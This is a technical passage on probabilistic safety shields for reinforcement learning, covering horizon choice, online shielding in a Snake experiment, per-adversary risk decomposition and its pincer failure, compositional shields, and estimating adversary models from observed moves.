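| Updates of the bay | lower bound | upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

After two updates, the algorithm can tell that crossing is safer, because the detour has a risk of at least 0.15. If the bay opened onto another thousand aisles, the algorithm could ignore them when computing the lowest risk. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 needs one more update to decide whether to allow the detour. It can then allow it because half of 0.225 is less than 0.12, even though the algorithm has not yet found the detour's exact risk of 0.20.

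The bounds can get stuck if the avatar can stay in a loop forever. For example, a fork-lift parked where nothing can hit it has no risk, but updating the action "stay parked" leaves an upper bound of 1 unchanged. The algorithm has to detect such loops while it is still building the model. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives a rewritten version that corrects several errors in the earlier paper. It reports that ordinary value iteration has a practical limit of a few million states and that, on some models, partial exploration gets tight bounds from a small fraction of the states.

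Partial exploration bounds the risk at one starting state, but a shield needs bounds at every state the learner reaches. Partial exploration also treats two PAC-MAN positions that differ by one distant dot as unrelated, and computes the same risk separately for each. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) combines partial exploration with abstraction by merging states into groups and refining the groups only when the exploration reaches a new part of the model.

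### Automatic methods and hand-made fragments

Recent automatic methods work on far smaller models than PAC-MAN's. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) tests a refinement method on models with up to a million states, and the method is up to twice as fast as PRISM. The taxi model of Schmidt and colleagues has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10⁷ on a 100 × 100 grid. Their method finds small combinations of conditions, such as "the battery level is at least 2", that are enough to make a state safe or unsafe, and merges states accordingly. It currently has to analyse the whole MDP first, but conditions found in a small version of a model often carry over to a larger one.

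*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) uses refinement to bound the risk of a neural network's policy. It checks one given policy rather than every action a learner might try. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) builds shields for systems with continuous variables, such as a bouncing ball. It divides the state space into a grid of equally large cells, and the user chooses the cell size. With four variables, halving the cell width in every direction produces 16 times as many cells, including in regions where the coarse grid was good enough.

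Jansen and colleagues could shrink a model as large as PAC-MAN because they did it by hand, without any computation on the full model. But the designer gets no warning when a hand-made fragment is wrong. If a game-based abstraction leaves out something important, its bounds on the risk become wide, whereas a hand-made fragment still returns a single number that looks exact. If the full task has a formal description, the designer can regain most of this assurance by running the dependency analysis, which takes very little computation. Many learning tasks have no such description and exist only as a simulator or a real warehouse, so the claim that the packages don't affect safety rests on the designer's judgement.

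## Looking only a few steps ahead

Even without the dots, the safety-relevant model of PAC-MAN has about 10¹² states. At eight bytes per state, one round of value iteration would need eight terabytes of memory, but the computer Jansen and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes. They therefore computed the risk over only ten steps, so the model checker could skip every position the agents cannot reach in that time.

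### Why risk over unlimited time is of little use

Besides saving memory, a short horizon helps a shield tell safer actions from riskier ones. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation in the paper's examples is often 1, even if PAC-MAN always makes the safest choice. Könighofer and colleagues explain in their overview article on shields that an event with a small chance of happening at any time will almost certainly happen eventually. When every action has a risk of 1, a shield with a fixed limit below 1 blocks them all, while a δ-shield blocks none of them because δ times 1 is never more than 1.

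The risks stop being useful well before they reach 1. Suppose that the avatar faces an unavoidable risk of 0.01 in every round. It can also take a shortcut, which has a risk of 0.20 in the first round and 0.01 in every later one. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 then decides as follows:

| Horizon in rounds | risk of ordinary move | risk of shortcut | half the shortcut's risk | shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
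| 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.100 | blocked |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.269 | 0.135 | blocked |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.339 | 0.170 | allowed |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 0.352 | allowed |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | allowed |

The shield starts to allow the shortcut at a horizon of 18 rounds, although the shortcut is as dangerous as before. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always make a δ-shield stricter. A fixed limit of 0.15, by contrast, is too strict at 20 rounds, where it also blocks the ordinary move.

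Jansen and colleagues also point out that their behaviour models are approximations whose errors accumulate as the horizon grows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the horizon could be the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

### What the horizon removes from the model

For example, five agents on a map with 250 nodes have 250⁵ ≈ 10¹² possible joint positions. If only 40 nodes lie within ten moves of each agent, at most 40⁵ ≈ 10⁸ joint positions matter for the next decision. That is almost 10,000 times fewer, and storing them at eight bytes each takes about 0.8 gigabytes.

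How many nodes the horizon removes depends on the map. In a long corridor without branches, an agent can reach only 21 nodes within ten moves, including its own. In an open hall laid out as a square grid, it can reach 221, so on a map of 250 nodes the horizon would remove very few of them.

To use this saving, Jansen and colleagues build a separate model for each decision state. The model checker starts from the agents' current positions, adds every state they can reach within the horizon, and computes the action risks. It then needs to keep only those few risk values.

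The decision states can be handled separately because a δ-shield never blocks the safest action. The lowest achievable risk in a state is therefore the same whether or not the shield is active in later states, so the computations can run in any order or in parallel.

However, this method saves memory but not computation. Neighbouring decision states have almost the same possible futures, and the model checker analyses them again for each state. In the illustration, 10¹² separate models with 10⁸ joint positions each contain 10²⁰ positions in total, whereas ten rounds of value iteration on the whole fragment would update only about 10¹³. Building the table this way is practical only if most decision states need no computation or if the models become much smaller, which is why Jansen and colleagues also split them by adversary.

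If every agent moves at most one edge per round, two agents more than 20 edges apart cannot meet within ten rounds. Leaving such a distant adversary out of the model therefore does not change any ten-round risk. If every adversary is that far away in a decision state, all the risks are zero, so the state needs no model checking and the shield blocks no actions.

This holds only if the distant adversary does not influence the nearer ones. Jansen and colleagues' models meet this condition because each adversary reacts only to the avatar. If fork-lifts gave way to one another, a distant fork-lift could make a nearer one turn into the avatar's aisle, and leaving out the distant one could understate the risk.

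In PAC-MAN, ignoring distant ghosts saves only a limited amount of computation because many ghosts will be within range. Even in the largest maze, which measures 27 by 25 squares, opposite corners are only about 50 moves apart.

### Moves or rounds

The figure of 20 edges is based on treating a step as a full round, in which every agent moves once. Jansen and colleagues state a horizon of "10 steps" but do not define a step. In their model, each transition moves only one agent, and a step limit in a model checker normally counts transitions. If theirs does too, ten steps would be five rounds with one ghost, or two rounds with four ghosts in the same model.

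*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), a later article with two of the same authors, defines the horizon as the number of turns taken by all agents, counted in full rounds. It also compares its computing times with those for the earlier horizon of 10 without converting the horizon's units. This suggests that the earlier paper meant rounds too, but doesn't settle the question. The examples below use rounds.

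### A mistake that the horizon misses

A fork-lift is at a junction, and another vehicle follows it perfectly from three nodes behind. The aisle straight ahead is a dead end eight nodes long and too narrow to turn round in, so a fork-lift that enters it can only drive on or wait. The fork-lift can instead turn onto a loop to the side, where it can stay ahead of its pursuer forever.

In each round the fork-lift moves first and the pursuer second. If the fork-lift enters the aisle and holds out for as long as possible, the chase goes as follows, with the junction at position 0:

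| After round | fork-lift | pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 (collision) |

At the junction, the aisle and the loop both have a ten-round risk of zero, so the shield allows both. One round into the aisle, the collision is within the horizon but unavoidable. Every action then has a risk of 1, so a δ-shield allows them all. With an eleven-round horizon, the aisle would have had a risk of 1 at the junction, and any δ-shield with δ above zero would have blocked it.

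If the fork-lift could turn round in the aisle, it could return to the junction after the first round and escape onto the loop. A ten-round shield would force it to do so, because driving on would then lead to a collision in exactly ten rounds. But with an aisle of nine nodes, the warning would again come one round too late. If "10 steps" in the paper means five rounds, even an aisle of three nodes could trap a fork-lift that cannot turn round.

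The horizon therefore has to cover the longest possible delay between the last avoidable mistake and the resulting violation. When the adversaries move at random, there may be no single point after which a violation is unavoidable, but a short horizon can still rank the actions wrongly, as it did with the detour in the four-state example.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend, as a reference value, a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, but they add that the horizon needed depends on the setting. Following the recommendation does not guarantee that the horizon is long enough. In the dead-end example, the aisle is eight steps long, so a horizon of ten meets the recommendation but still fails, because the horizon needed depends on the pursuer's distance as well as the aisle's length.

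Jansen and colleagues saw a similar failure in PAC-MAN. With three or four ghosts, a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not keep PAC-MAN from being encircled before it finished the game. The short horizon is a likely cause, but computing the risk for each ghost separately may also have contributed, because it takes more than one ghost to encircle PAC-MAN.

### A stricter rule at the horizon

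The recursion for action risks starts with x(s, 0) = 0 for every state s that is not bad. It therefore assigns zero risk to a fork-lift that is in a dead end, one node ahead of its pursuer, when the horizon ends. A more cautious rule sets x(s, 0) = 0 only if s belongs to a set K of states known to be safe, and x(s, 0) = 1 otherwise.

K must contain no bad states, and from every state in K the avatar must have an action that keeps it in K whatever the adversaries do. The largest such set is the *winning region*, which deterministic shields already use. Any smaller set with the same property also works. For a warehouse robot, K could be the set of states where the robot is parked in a bay that no other vehicle can enter.

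With this rule, the computed risk is never lower than the true risk over unlimited time, because the starting values do not understate that risk and each round of value iteration only averages these values and takes the lowest average. In the dead end, the position after ten rounds is not in K, so entering the aisle gets a risk of 1 and the shield blocks it at the junction. The states on the loop are in K, so the loop keeps a risk of zero.

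Könighofer and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a method for continuous systems that uses a similar rule. Before each action, the method checks whether a backup policy could still reach a permanently safe state within k steps. If not, the backup policy takes over.

The stricter rule can make low-risk actions look dangerous. Suppose one route leads to a hall where another vehicle traps the avatar with probability 0.01, and the only other route has a risk of 0.20 and then leads to a parking bay. Because the hall is not in K, the rule assigns the first route a risk of 1 instead of 0.01. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 then blocks that route and forces the avatar onto the other, which is 20 times as dangerous.

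Finding K can also take a lot of computation. The standard algorithm for the winning region runs in time linear in the size of the model, but it has to go through the whole fragment, which the short horizon was supposed to avoid. A designer can specify a smaller set by hand, but this overstates more risks.

The rule may not help in the PAC-MAN examples. If the true risk over unlimited time is 1, any bound that does not understate it is also 1, and the shield assigns every action the same risk. The designer can instead fix the length of the mission and bound only the risk that remains after the horizon. For example, if the avatar always has a fallback with a risk of at most 0.002 per round, and 50 rounds remain after the horizon, a starting value of 0.1 is enough for every state that is not bad.

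### Computing risks while the agent moves

A table of risks for all decision states includes many states that the agent will never reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the risks only for the next decision. This method, called *online shielding*, computes them in the time between decisions. While a robot drives down a corridor, for example, the model checker works out which exits from the next crossing are too dangerous.

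The computation starts once the avatar has chosen a corridor. Crossing it takes t rounds, during which only the adversaries make choices. The avatar then chooses again, and the model continues for another h rounds. Each state records how many rounds have passed, so no state can occur twice on the same path. The model checker can therefore compute all the risks in a single backward pass instead of repeating passes until the values settle.

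The adversaries may be in several places when the avatar arrives. The formal definition of the online shield averages the risk of each exit over these possibilities, which can hide a danger. Suppose that another robot ahead will turn left or right with equal probability, and that following it into the same corridor has a risk of 0.4. Each exit then has an average risk of 0.2, so a δ-shield allows both. Once the other robot has turned left, the true risk is 0.4 for the left exit and zero for the right.

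For this reason, Könighofer and colleagues also describe an update after each adversary's decision, if enough time remains. The transition probabilities do not change, so the model checker can reuse its earlier results and only has to start from the new state. An exit with a risk of zero needs no update, because it is safe within the horizon whatever the adversaries do.

Online shielding also works on maps that the designer did not know in advance or that change over time. But the computation may not finish before the avatar reaches the crossing, so the avatar needs a harmless alternative such as waiting. If every state requires a decision, there is almost no time to compute and each model becomes larger. The method therefore suits a robot in long corridors better than a PAC-MAN that can turn round after every move.

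### The Snake experiment

Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie. The learner controlled one snake and a previously trained agent controlled the other.

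The snakes choose a direction only at crossings. The safety specification forbids the heads from colliding and the learner's snake from running into either body. To describe the bodies, the model stores each snake's head and tail and the crossings it covers.

The timing test consisted of 200 shield computations on one map, for snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29 rounds:

| Horizon | computing time |
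|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second in every case |
| 20 | under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| close to 30 | over 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

The computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but only slightly with the length of the snakes. A complete table would grow exponentially with their length, because a longer body can bend in more ways, while an online computation starts from the snakes' current positions. The paper cites about six hours for precomputing the PAC-MAN shield with a horizon of 10, but the comparison is rough because the games differ.

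In the first learning test, a simple agent trained with a horizon of 15, and the shield allowed only the safest corridors at each crossing. During training, the agent never lost a game to a collision. Afterwards, with the shield still active, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent without a shield won 54.

This comparison favours the shield. The learner used only the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent could not learn to avoid the other snake. The result shows that the shield can handle collisions for an agent that ignores them, but not that it helps a more capable agent.

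The second set of tests used neural networks, which received the positions of both snakes and trained for 270,000 steps. One agent was rewarded mainly for eating apples. Another agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant taking more risks. Könighofer and colleagues compared training without a shield, with an ordinary shield, and with "informed" shields, which also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked action.

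All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. But for the apple-eating agent, an informed shield with a risk limit of 0.01 did slightly worse than one with a limit of 0.5. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to eat its own apples.

Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters also let the agents play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games the order was reversed, and the agents that had trained without a shield earned more reward and had fewer collisions. The penalties from the strict informed shield reduced the number of collisions for the apple-eating agent, but it still collided more often than the one that had trained without a shield.

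One explanation is that an ordinary shield keeps the agent from experiencing what dangerous actions lead to, so the agent gets no signal to avoid them. For the informed shields, Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield penalises a turn that could lead to a collision several moves later, which may make it hard for the agent to learn why the turn is dangerous.

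After training, the agents also played 1,000 games with a shield that had a risk limit of 0.01. They all performed about equally well and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the shield after training.

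## Computing risk for one adversary at a time

A short horizon makes each computation smaller but does not reduce the number of starting states. On the 250-node map, the avatar and four adversaries have about 10¹² joint positions, and the shield may need the risks for any of them. Jansen and colleagues therefore analyse the avatar with each adversary separately, as if the others were not there, and then combine the results. This gives the largest reduction within the fragment, but it assumes independence, which does not hold in general.

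### Four small tables instead of one large one

An avatar and one adversary have 250² = 62,500 joint positions. Four adversaries need four tables of this size, with 250,000 entries in total, about four million times fewer than 10¹². Before each move, the shield looks up the avatar's position paired with each adversary's position, and combines the four risks for each action.

The horizon and the split work best together. Suppose again that 40 nodes lie within ten moves of each agent. From any starting pair, the avatar and one adversary can then reach at most 40² = 1,600 joint positions. Over all 250,000 starting pairs, that makes 4 × 10⁸ positions to analyse, compared with 10²⁰ using the horizon alone. The split still needs a horizon even though a laptop can easily hold 62,500 pairs, because without one the separate risks can all reach 1, just as the joint risk can.

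The numbers that Jansen and colleagues report are consistent with this. For their largest maze, with four ghosts, they ran the model checker 269,426 times, or about 67,000 times per ghost, which is the right order of magnitude if each starting state is a pair of positions. They put the models at roughly 10⁶ states each. A pair model with 250 nodes has 125,000 states once it records whose turn it is, and a counter for the ten steps would bring it to about a million, though the paper does not break the figure down.

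### Combining the separate risks

The inclusion-exclusion principle gives the probability that at least one of several events happens. For collisions with two adversaries, A and B, it is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term corrects for counting the cases with both collisions twice. The separate analyses supply P(A) and P(B), but not P(A and B). Jansen and colleagues fill this gap by stating that a crash with one adversary is "stochastically independent" of a crash with the others. The preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), makes the same claim. If it is true, P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B), and for separate risks p₁, …, p_m the combined risk is

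1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_m).

For example, separate risks of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0 combine to 1 − 0.90 · 0.95 · 0.98 · 1 ≈ 0.162. With four adversaries, the full inclusion-exclusion formula has 15 terms. Four come directly from the separate analyses, and the other 11 are calculated from those four by assuming independence.

The shield has to combine the risks from the adversaries before blocking any action. Suppose that turning left has a risk of 0 with A and 0.2 with B, and that turning right has a risk of 0.3 with A and 0 with B. A δ-shield for A alone allows only the left turn, and one for B alone allows only the right turn, so together they leave no action. Combining the risks first gives 0.2 for left and 0.3 for right, and a shield with δ = 0.5 then allows both turns.

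### When collisions are independent

The claim is correct if the avatar follows a route fixed in advance and the adversaries move independently of one another. In the models of Jansen and colleagues, each adversary's next move depends only on its own position and the avatar's zone. On a fixed route, the avatar's position in every round is known beforehand, so each adversary's path, and whether it hits the avatar, depends only on that adversary's own random draws. The collisions are therefore independent, and the product formula is exact.

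(The game restarts after the first collision, so two collisions can never actually happen in the same game. This does not matter for the calculation, because the probability of at least one collision stays the same if the game is imagined to continue.)

Independence can fail once the avatar reacts to what it sees. Suppose that vehicle A comes round a corner with probability 0.5, and compare two policies for the avatar:

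- **Retreat.** If A comes, the avatar backs into a busy crossing, where A and B each hit it with probability 0.2, independently. If A stays away, nothing can hit the avatar.
- **Stay or go.** If A comes, the avatar stays where it is, and A hits it with probability 0.2. If A stays away, the avatar drives on, and B hits it with probability 0.2.

Under both policies, the avatar hits A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.1, so the formula gives a collision probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The true probability is 0.5 · (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 for the first policy and 0.20 for the second. The formula overstates the risk when the same situations expose the avatar to both vehicles, and understates it when avoiding one vehicle exposes the avatar to the other.

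Adversaries that react to one another cause the same kind of error. Suppose two fork-lifts coordinate so that exactly one of them drives into the avatar's aisle, each with probability 0.5, and meeting either one means a collision. The formula gives a collision probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 1.

For a single policy, the formula understates the risk from two adversaries by at most p₁ · p₂, because the probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. When both probabilities are 0.1, the error is at most 0.01, which would rarely change a shield's decision.

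### The pincer

However, each analysis computes an action's risk by assuming that the avatar will make the safest available choice at every later step, where "safest" means safest against the one adversary in the model. The four analyses can therefore assume different policies, each with its own escape, but the avatar can follow only one.

The following example is derived from the definitions and is not a result of the paper. A fork-lift is at a junction, position 0, with vehicle A directly behind it at position −1. A narrow corridor lies ahead of the fork-lift, with vehicle B at the far end, at position 6. In each round the fork-lift moves first, and then A and B each drive one position towards it. Outside the corridor, the aisles form loops on which the fork-lift could stay ahead of a single pursuer forever.

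With only A in the model, the fork-lift can drive through the corridor and out onto a loop, and A never catches up. With only B in the model, it can enter the corridor, turn round and leave the way it came. Entering the corridor therefore has a separate risk of zero with each vehicle, whatever the horizon, and the combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0. With both vehicles present, this is what happens if the fork-lift enters and holds out for as long as possible:

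| After round | A | fork-lift | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 (collision) |

If the fork-lift waits or turns back at any point, A hits it instead. The true risk of entering the corridor is 1.

Now suppose the fork-lift could also turn into a side aisle at the junction. A and B cannot reach it there, but a third vehicle hits it with probability 0.05. The side aisle gets a computed risk of 0.05 and the corridor gets zero. A δ-shield with any δ above zero blocks the side aisle, because δ · 0.05 is more than 0, and forces the fork-lift into the corridor. Without a shield, the fork-lift could have chosen the side aisle.

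The assumption of independence is not to blame here. Once the fork-lift is in the corridor, its two ways out have these risks:

| Plan | hits A | hits B | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| turn back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| lowest value in each column | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each plan is certain to end in a collision, and the formula would give the correct risk for either one. The error comes from taking the lowest value in each column before combining the columns. Unlike the error for a single policy, this error can be as large as 1 even when all the separate risks are zero.

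### One escape route for all adversaries

A sound upper bound has to use the same escape for every adversary. Let π be one rule for everything the avatar does after action a, and let r_i(a, π) be the probability of hitting adversary i within the horizon under that rule. Then

action risk of a ≤ P(any collision after a, under π) ≤ r₁(a, π) + … + r_m(a, π).

The first inequality holds because the action risk is the lowest probability over all later policies, and π is one of these. The second is the union bound, which holds even when the events are not independent. In the pincer, the corridor's bound is at least 1 for every choice of π, while the side aisle's bound is still 0.05. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.1 therefore blocks the corridor and allows the side aisle. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 that treats the bounds as risks does the same.

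The tables stay small only if the avatar's escape policy π ignores all the adversaries, as in "drive to the nearest parking bay and stay there". If π depended on where A is, the avatar's risk of hitting B would too, and the model of the avatar and B does not contain A. The designer can compute the bound for several routes that ignore the adversaries and keep the lowest, since each bound is valid. The bounds hold even if the adversaries coordinate their moves, provided that each adversary's behaviour model is right.

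This bound can be far too cautious, because a real avatar can react to what it sees. Suppose again that a vehicle ahead turns left or right with equal probability, and that following it into the same aisle always causes a collision. An avatar that watches the vehicle and takes the other aisle has no risk, while every route fixed in advance that goes left or right has a risk of 0.5. Adding the risks can also count the same danger twice. If two vehicles drive in convoy and block an aisle together with probability 0.3, the sum is 0.6 instead of 0.3. With many adversaries, the sum can exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

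With more computer memory, a designer can let the escape react to one adversary, such as the nearest. The model for each other adversary then contains three agents and has 250³ ≈ 16 million joint positions, which is still manageable.

The largest separate risk is still a lower bound on the true risk, because whatever the avatar does, it is at least as likely to hit a given adversary as it would be if it were avoiding only that one. For the corridor, the two bounds are 0 and 1, a range wide enough to show the designer that the adversaries have to be analysed together. Analysing the avatar with two adversaries at a time would reveal the pincer. Four adversaries form six pairs, so this takes six models with about 94 million joint positions in total. But pairwise models can miss the danger when three adversaries close in on a three-way junction, just as the separate models miss the pincer.

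### The same shortcut in aviation and driving

Aircraft collision avoidance has the same problem. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the best solution would model all the intruding aircraft together, but the state space of such a model grows exponentially with their number. Engineers therefore solve the problem separately for each intruder and combine the results, for example by adding an action's values across intruders or taking the lowest.

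*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes how two systems handle multiple intruders. TCAS works out the best manoeuvre for each intruder in isolation. If the manoeuvres point in the same direction, it issues the strongest one, and if they conflict, it applies heuristic rules. The newer ACAS X computes the expected utility of each action against each intruder, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

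If utility consisted only of safety, the ACAS X rule would amount to giving each action the largest of the risks computed separately for each adversary, which is only a lower bound on the true risk. In the pincer, the rule would assign the corridor zero risk. The approximation is easier to defend for aircraft than for a PAC-MAN maze with four ghosts because, according to the review, most aircraft encounters involve only one intruder.

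*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) searched three-aircraft simulations for likely failures of ACAS X. In one encounter, all the aircraft received conflicting pairwise messages about which should climb and which should descend. None manoeuvred, and the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds. In another, the aircraft had too little room to manoeuvre. These encounters are extremely rare, and it is unclear whether any system could have resolved them, so they do not show that pairwise analysis caused the failures.

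*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a learned correction to the combined pairwise values, which can reduce their error. On a problem with several pedestrians and another with several fishing boats, the corrected version did better than both the plain decomposition and a policy trained on the whole problem. But the learned correction can be wrong, so a shield could not use the corrected values as a bound.

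*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) uses a model checker for city driving to compute how likely each action is to lead to the goal safely, and allows only actions whose probability is above a threshold. It trains the agent under this constraint on a canonical scenario. Applying the model checker's results for a simple scene to a crowded one requires a separate argument that the avatar can avoid all the dangers with the same manoeuvre.

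### Shields that rely on each other's guarantees

If the other vehicles also have shields, the designer can split the problem and still prove that the whole system is safe. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a small shield for each agent from the few variables the agent can observe. These shields ignore probabilities and rule out every violation possible in the model.

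The main example is a platoon of cars driving in a line. Every car except the first has its own agent, which knows its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Once a second, the agent accelerates or brakes at 2 m/s², or keeps its speed. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

No separate shield exists for most of the cars, because a car cannot stop the one behind from running into it. After a crash both cars come to a standstill, and the car that was hit can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by building each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. This assumption is justified because the shield of the car behind guarantees it. The rearmost car needs no assumption because there is no car behind it.

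Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on the guarantees of earlier agents. The designer has to prove that each agent's shield can keep its guarantee as long as the earlier agents keep theirs. If every proof succeeds, a theorem in the paper shows that the shields together keep the whole system safe, without any communication while it runs.

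The fixed order prevents circular arguments. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite sides, and each promises to stay off it as long as the other does. If both drive onto it at the same moment, they crash even though neither has broken a promise.

The small shields took far less time to compute than a single large one. For a platoon of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, which made the model much smaller. With this smaller model, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the original maximum of 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. Because all the cars have the same task, the researchers reused that shield throughout a ten-car platoon.

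A second example is a chemical plant with ten connected production units, which must not overflow or leave the consumers without supply. One of the last units in the chain cannot guarantee its supply on its own, because its outside provider may not meet the full demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore added the requirement that none of the units before it may run empty. Computing all the shields then took less than a second.

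They chose these guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art". If a guarantee is too weak, a later agent has no shield, and if it is too strong, the agent that has to keep it may have none. When the split fails, the designer finds that a shield does not exist and has to look for a better guarantee, whereas the product formula would still return a reassuring number.

This method cannot repair the PAC-MAN shield because the ghosts are not bound by any guarantees. It suits a warehouse where one company controls all the fork-lifts. For example, each shield could guarantee that its fork-lift never enters a narrow corridor while another vehicle is inside or about to enter from the other end. This would rule out the pincer if the designer also decides which vehicle gives way when two arrive at the same time.

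*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order. A small example shows what agents lose if each has to be safe whatever the others do. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. An agent that knows nothing about the other must always choose 0, even if the team would get the most reward when only the first agent chooses 1. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

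The method checks all the promises together. It looks for a set of states in which each agent has a list of permitted actions, and any combination of those actions keeps the system in the set and breaks no promise. If the system starts in the set, it stays there at every step, so the agents can safely rely on each other. In three of the six test environments, including a warehouse, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety rule without such promises. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 combinations of promises and proved up to 390 of them safe.

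The check uses a model of the whole environment and a small automaton for each promise. It therefore lets the agents act separately but still needs the large joint model, which the method of Brorholt and colleagues avoids. Adalat and colleagues leave promises about probabilities to future work. For a shield that accepts some risk, such a promise might be that a fork-lift enters an occupied corridor with probability at most 0.01. The union bound could then add up the risks from all the fork-lifts.

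## Learning how the adversaries behave

Every risk computed so far depends on the adversaries' behaviour models. A designer rarely knows the true probabilities of the adversaries' moves, so Jansen and colleagues estimate them by watching the adversaries and counting their moves.

### From observed moves to probabilities

Jansen and colleagues observe each adversary in several small arenas until more data would be unlikely to change the estimates much. An adversary's next move can depend on where the avatar is, but keeping a separate count for every pair of positions would need far too much data, since a map with 250 nodes has 62,500 pairs. The researchers therefore group the avatar's positions into zones relative to the adversary. For example, distinguishing near from far, north from south, and east from west gives eight zones. They assume that the adversary behaves the same way wherever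 the avatar is within a zone.

Let N(v, v′, c) be the number of times the adversary moved from node v to node v′ while the avatar was in zone c. The estimated probability of that move is

B(v′ | v, c) = N(v, v′, c) / Σ over w of N(v, w, c),

where the sum runs over all nodes w that the adversary can move to from v. For example, an observer might watch a fork-lift at a junction with three exits, 40 times for each of three zones:

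| Avatar's zone | north | east | south | estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, to the north | 34 | 5 | 1 | 0.85, 0.125, 0.025 |
| far, to the north | 22 | 10 | 8 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 |
| near, to the south | 4 | 0 | 36 | 0.10, 0, 0.90 |

This fork-lift tends to drive towards the avatar, especially when the avatar is close.

Jansen and colleagues learn each adversary's model once and reuse it on every map, including the largest maze. However, their formula counts moves along particular edges, and a new map has different edges. The paper says that the models do not depend on exact positions but does not explain how the counts transfer to a new map. One way would be to count moves by direction and type of junction, so that all junctions with exits to the north, east and south share one table of counts.

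### Sampling error, zone error and missing moves

With few observations, the counts can differ from the true probabilities by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits this sampling error. If a move has probability p and makes up a fraction q of n independent observations, then

P(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

For an error below 0.05 with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01 at t = 0.05, which gives n = ln(200) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 1,060 observations. With the 40 observations in the example, the margin of error is 0.26, so the estimate of 0.85 shows only that the true probability is above about 0.59. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

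All 1,060 observations have to come from the same type of junction and the same zone. If that combination occurs once in a thousand moves, the observer has to record about a million moves. Getting many estimates right at once takes comparatively little extra data. To have 100 probabilities all within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the designer allows each a failure probability of 0.0001, which raises the number of observations per situation from 1,060 to about 1,980.

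Zone error arises because a zone merges situations in which the adversary behaves differently. Suppose PAC-MAN is just north of a ghost, but a wall between them means that the ghost's shortest route to PAC-MAN starts southwards. In another position in the same zone, there is no wall, so the shortest route starts northwards. If the ghost always takes the shortest route and the training games contain both positions equally often, the histogram gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which is wrong in both positions. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce the error. The average would also be different on a map with more walls.

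Smaller zones reduce this error but leave less data for each. If 8,000 observations are spread evenly over eight zones, each zone has 1,000 observations, which gives a margin of about 0.05 at 99% confidence. With 80 zones, each has 100 observations and the margin grows to 0.16. If the designer has separate data for the merged situations, game-based abstraction can keep the range of probabilities instead of the average.

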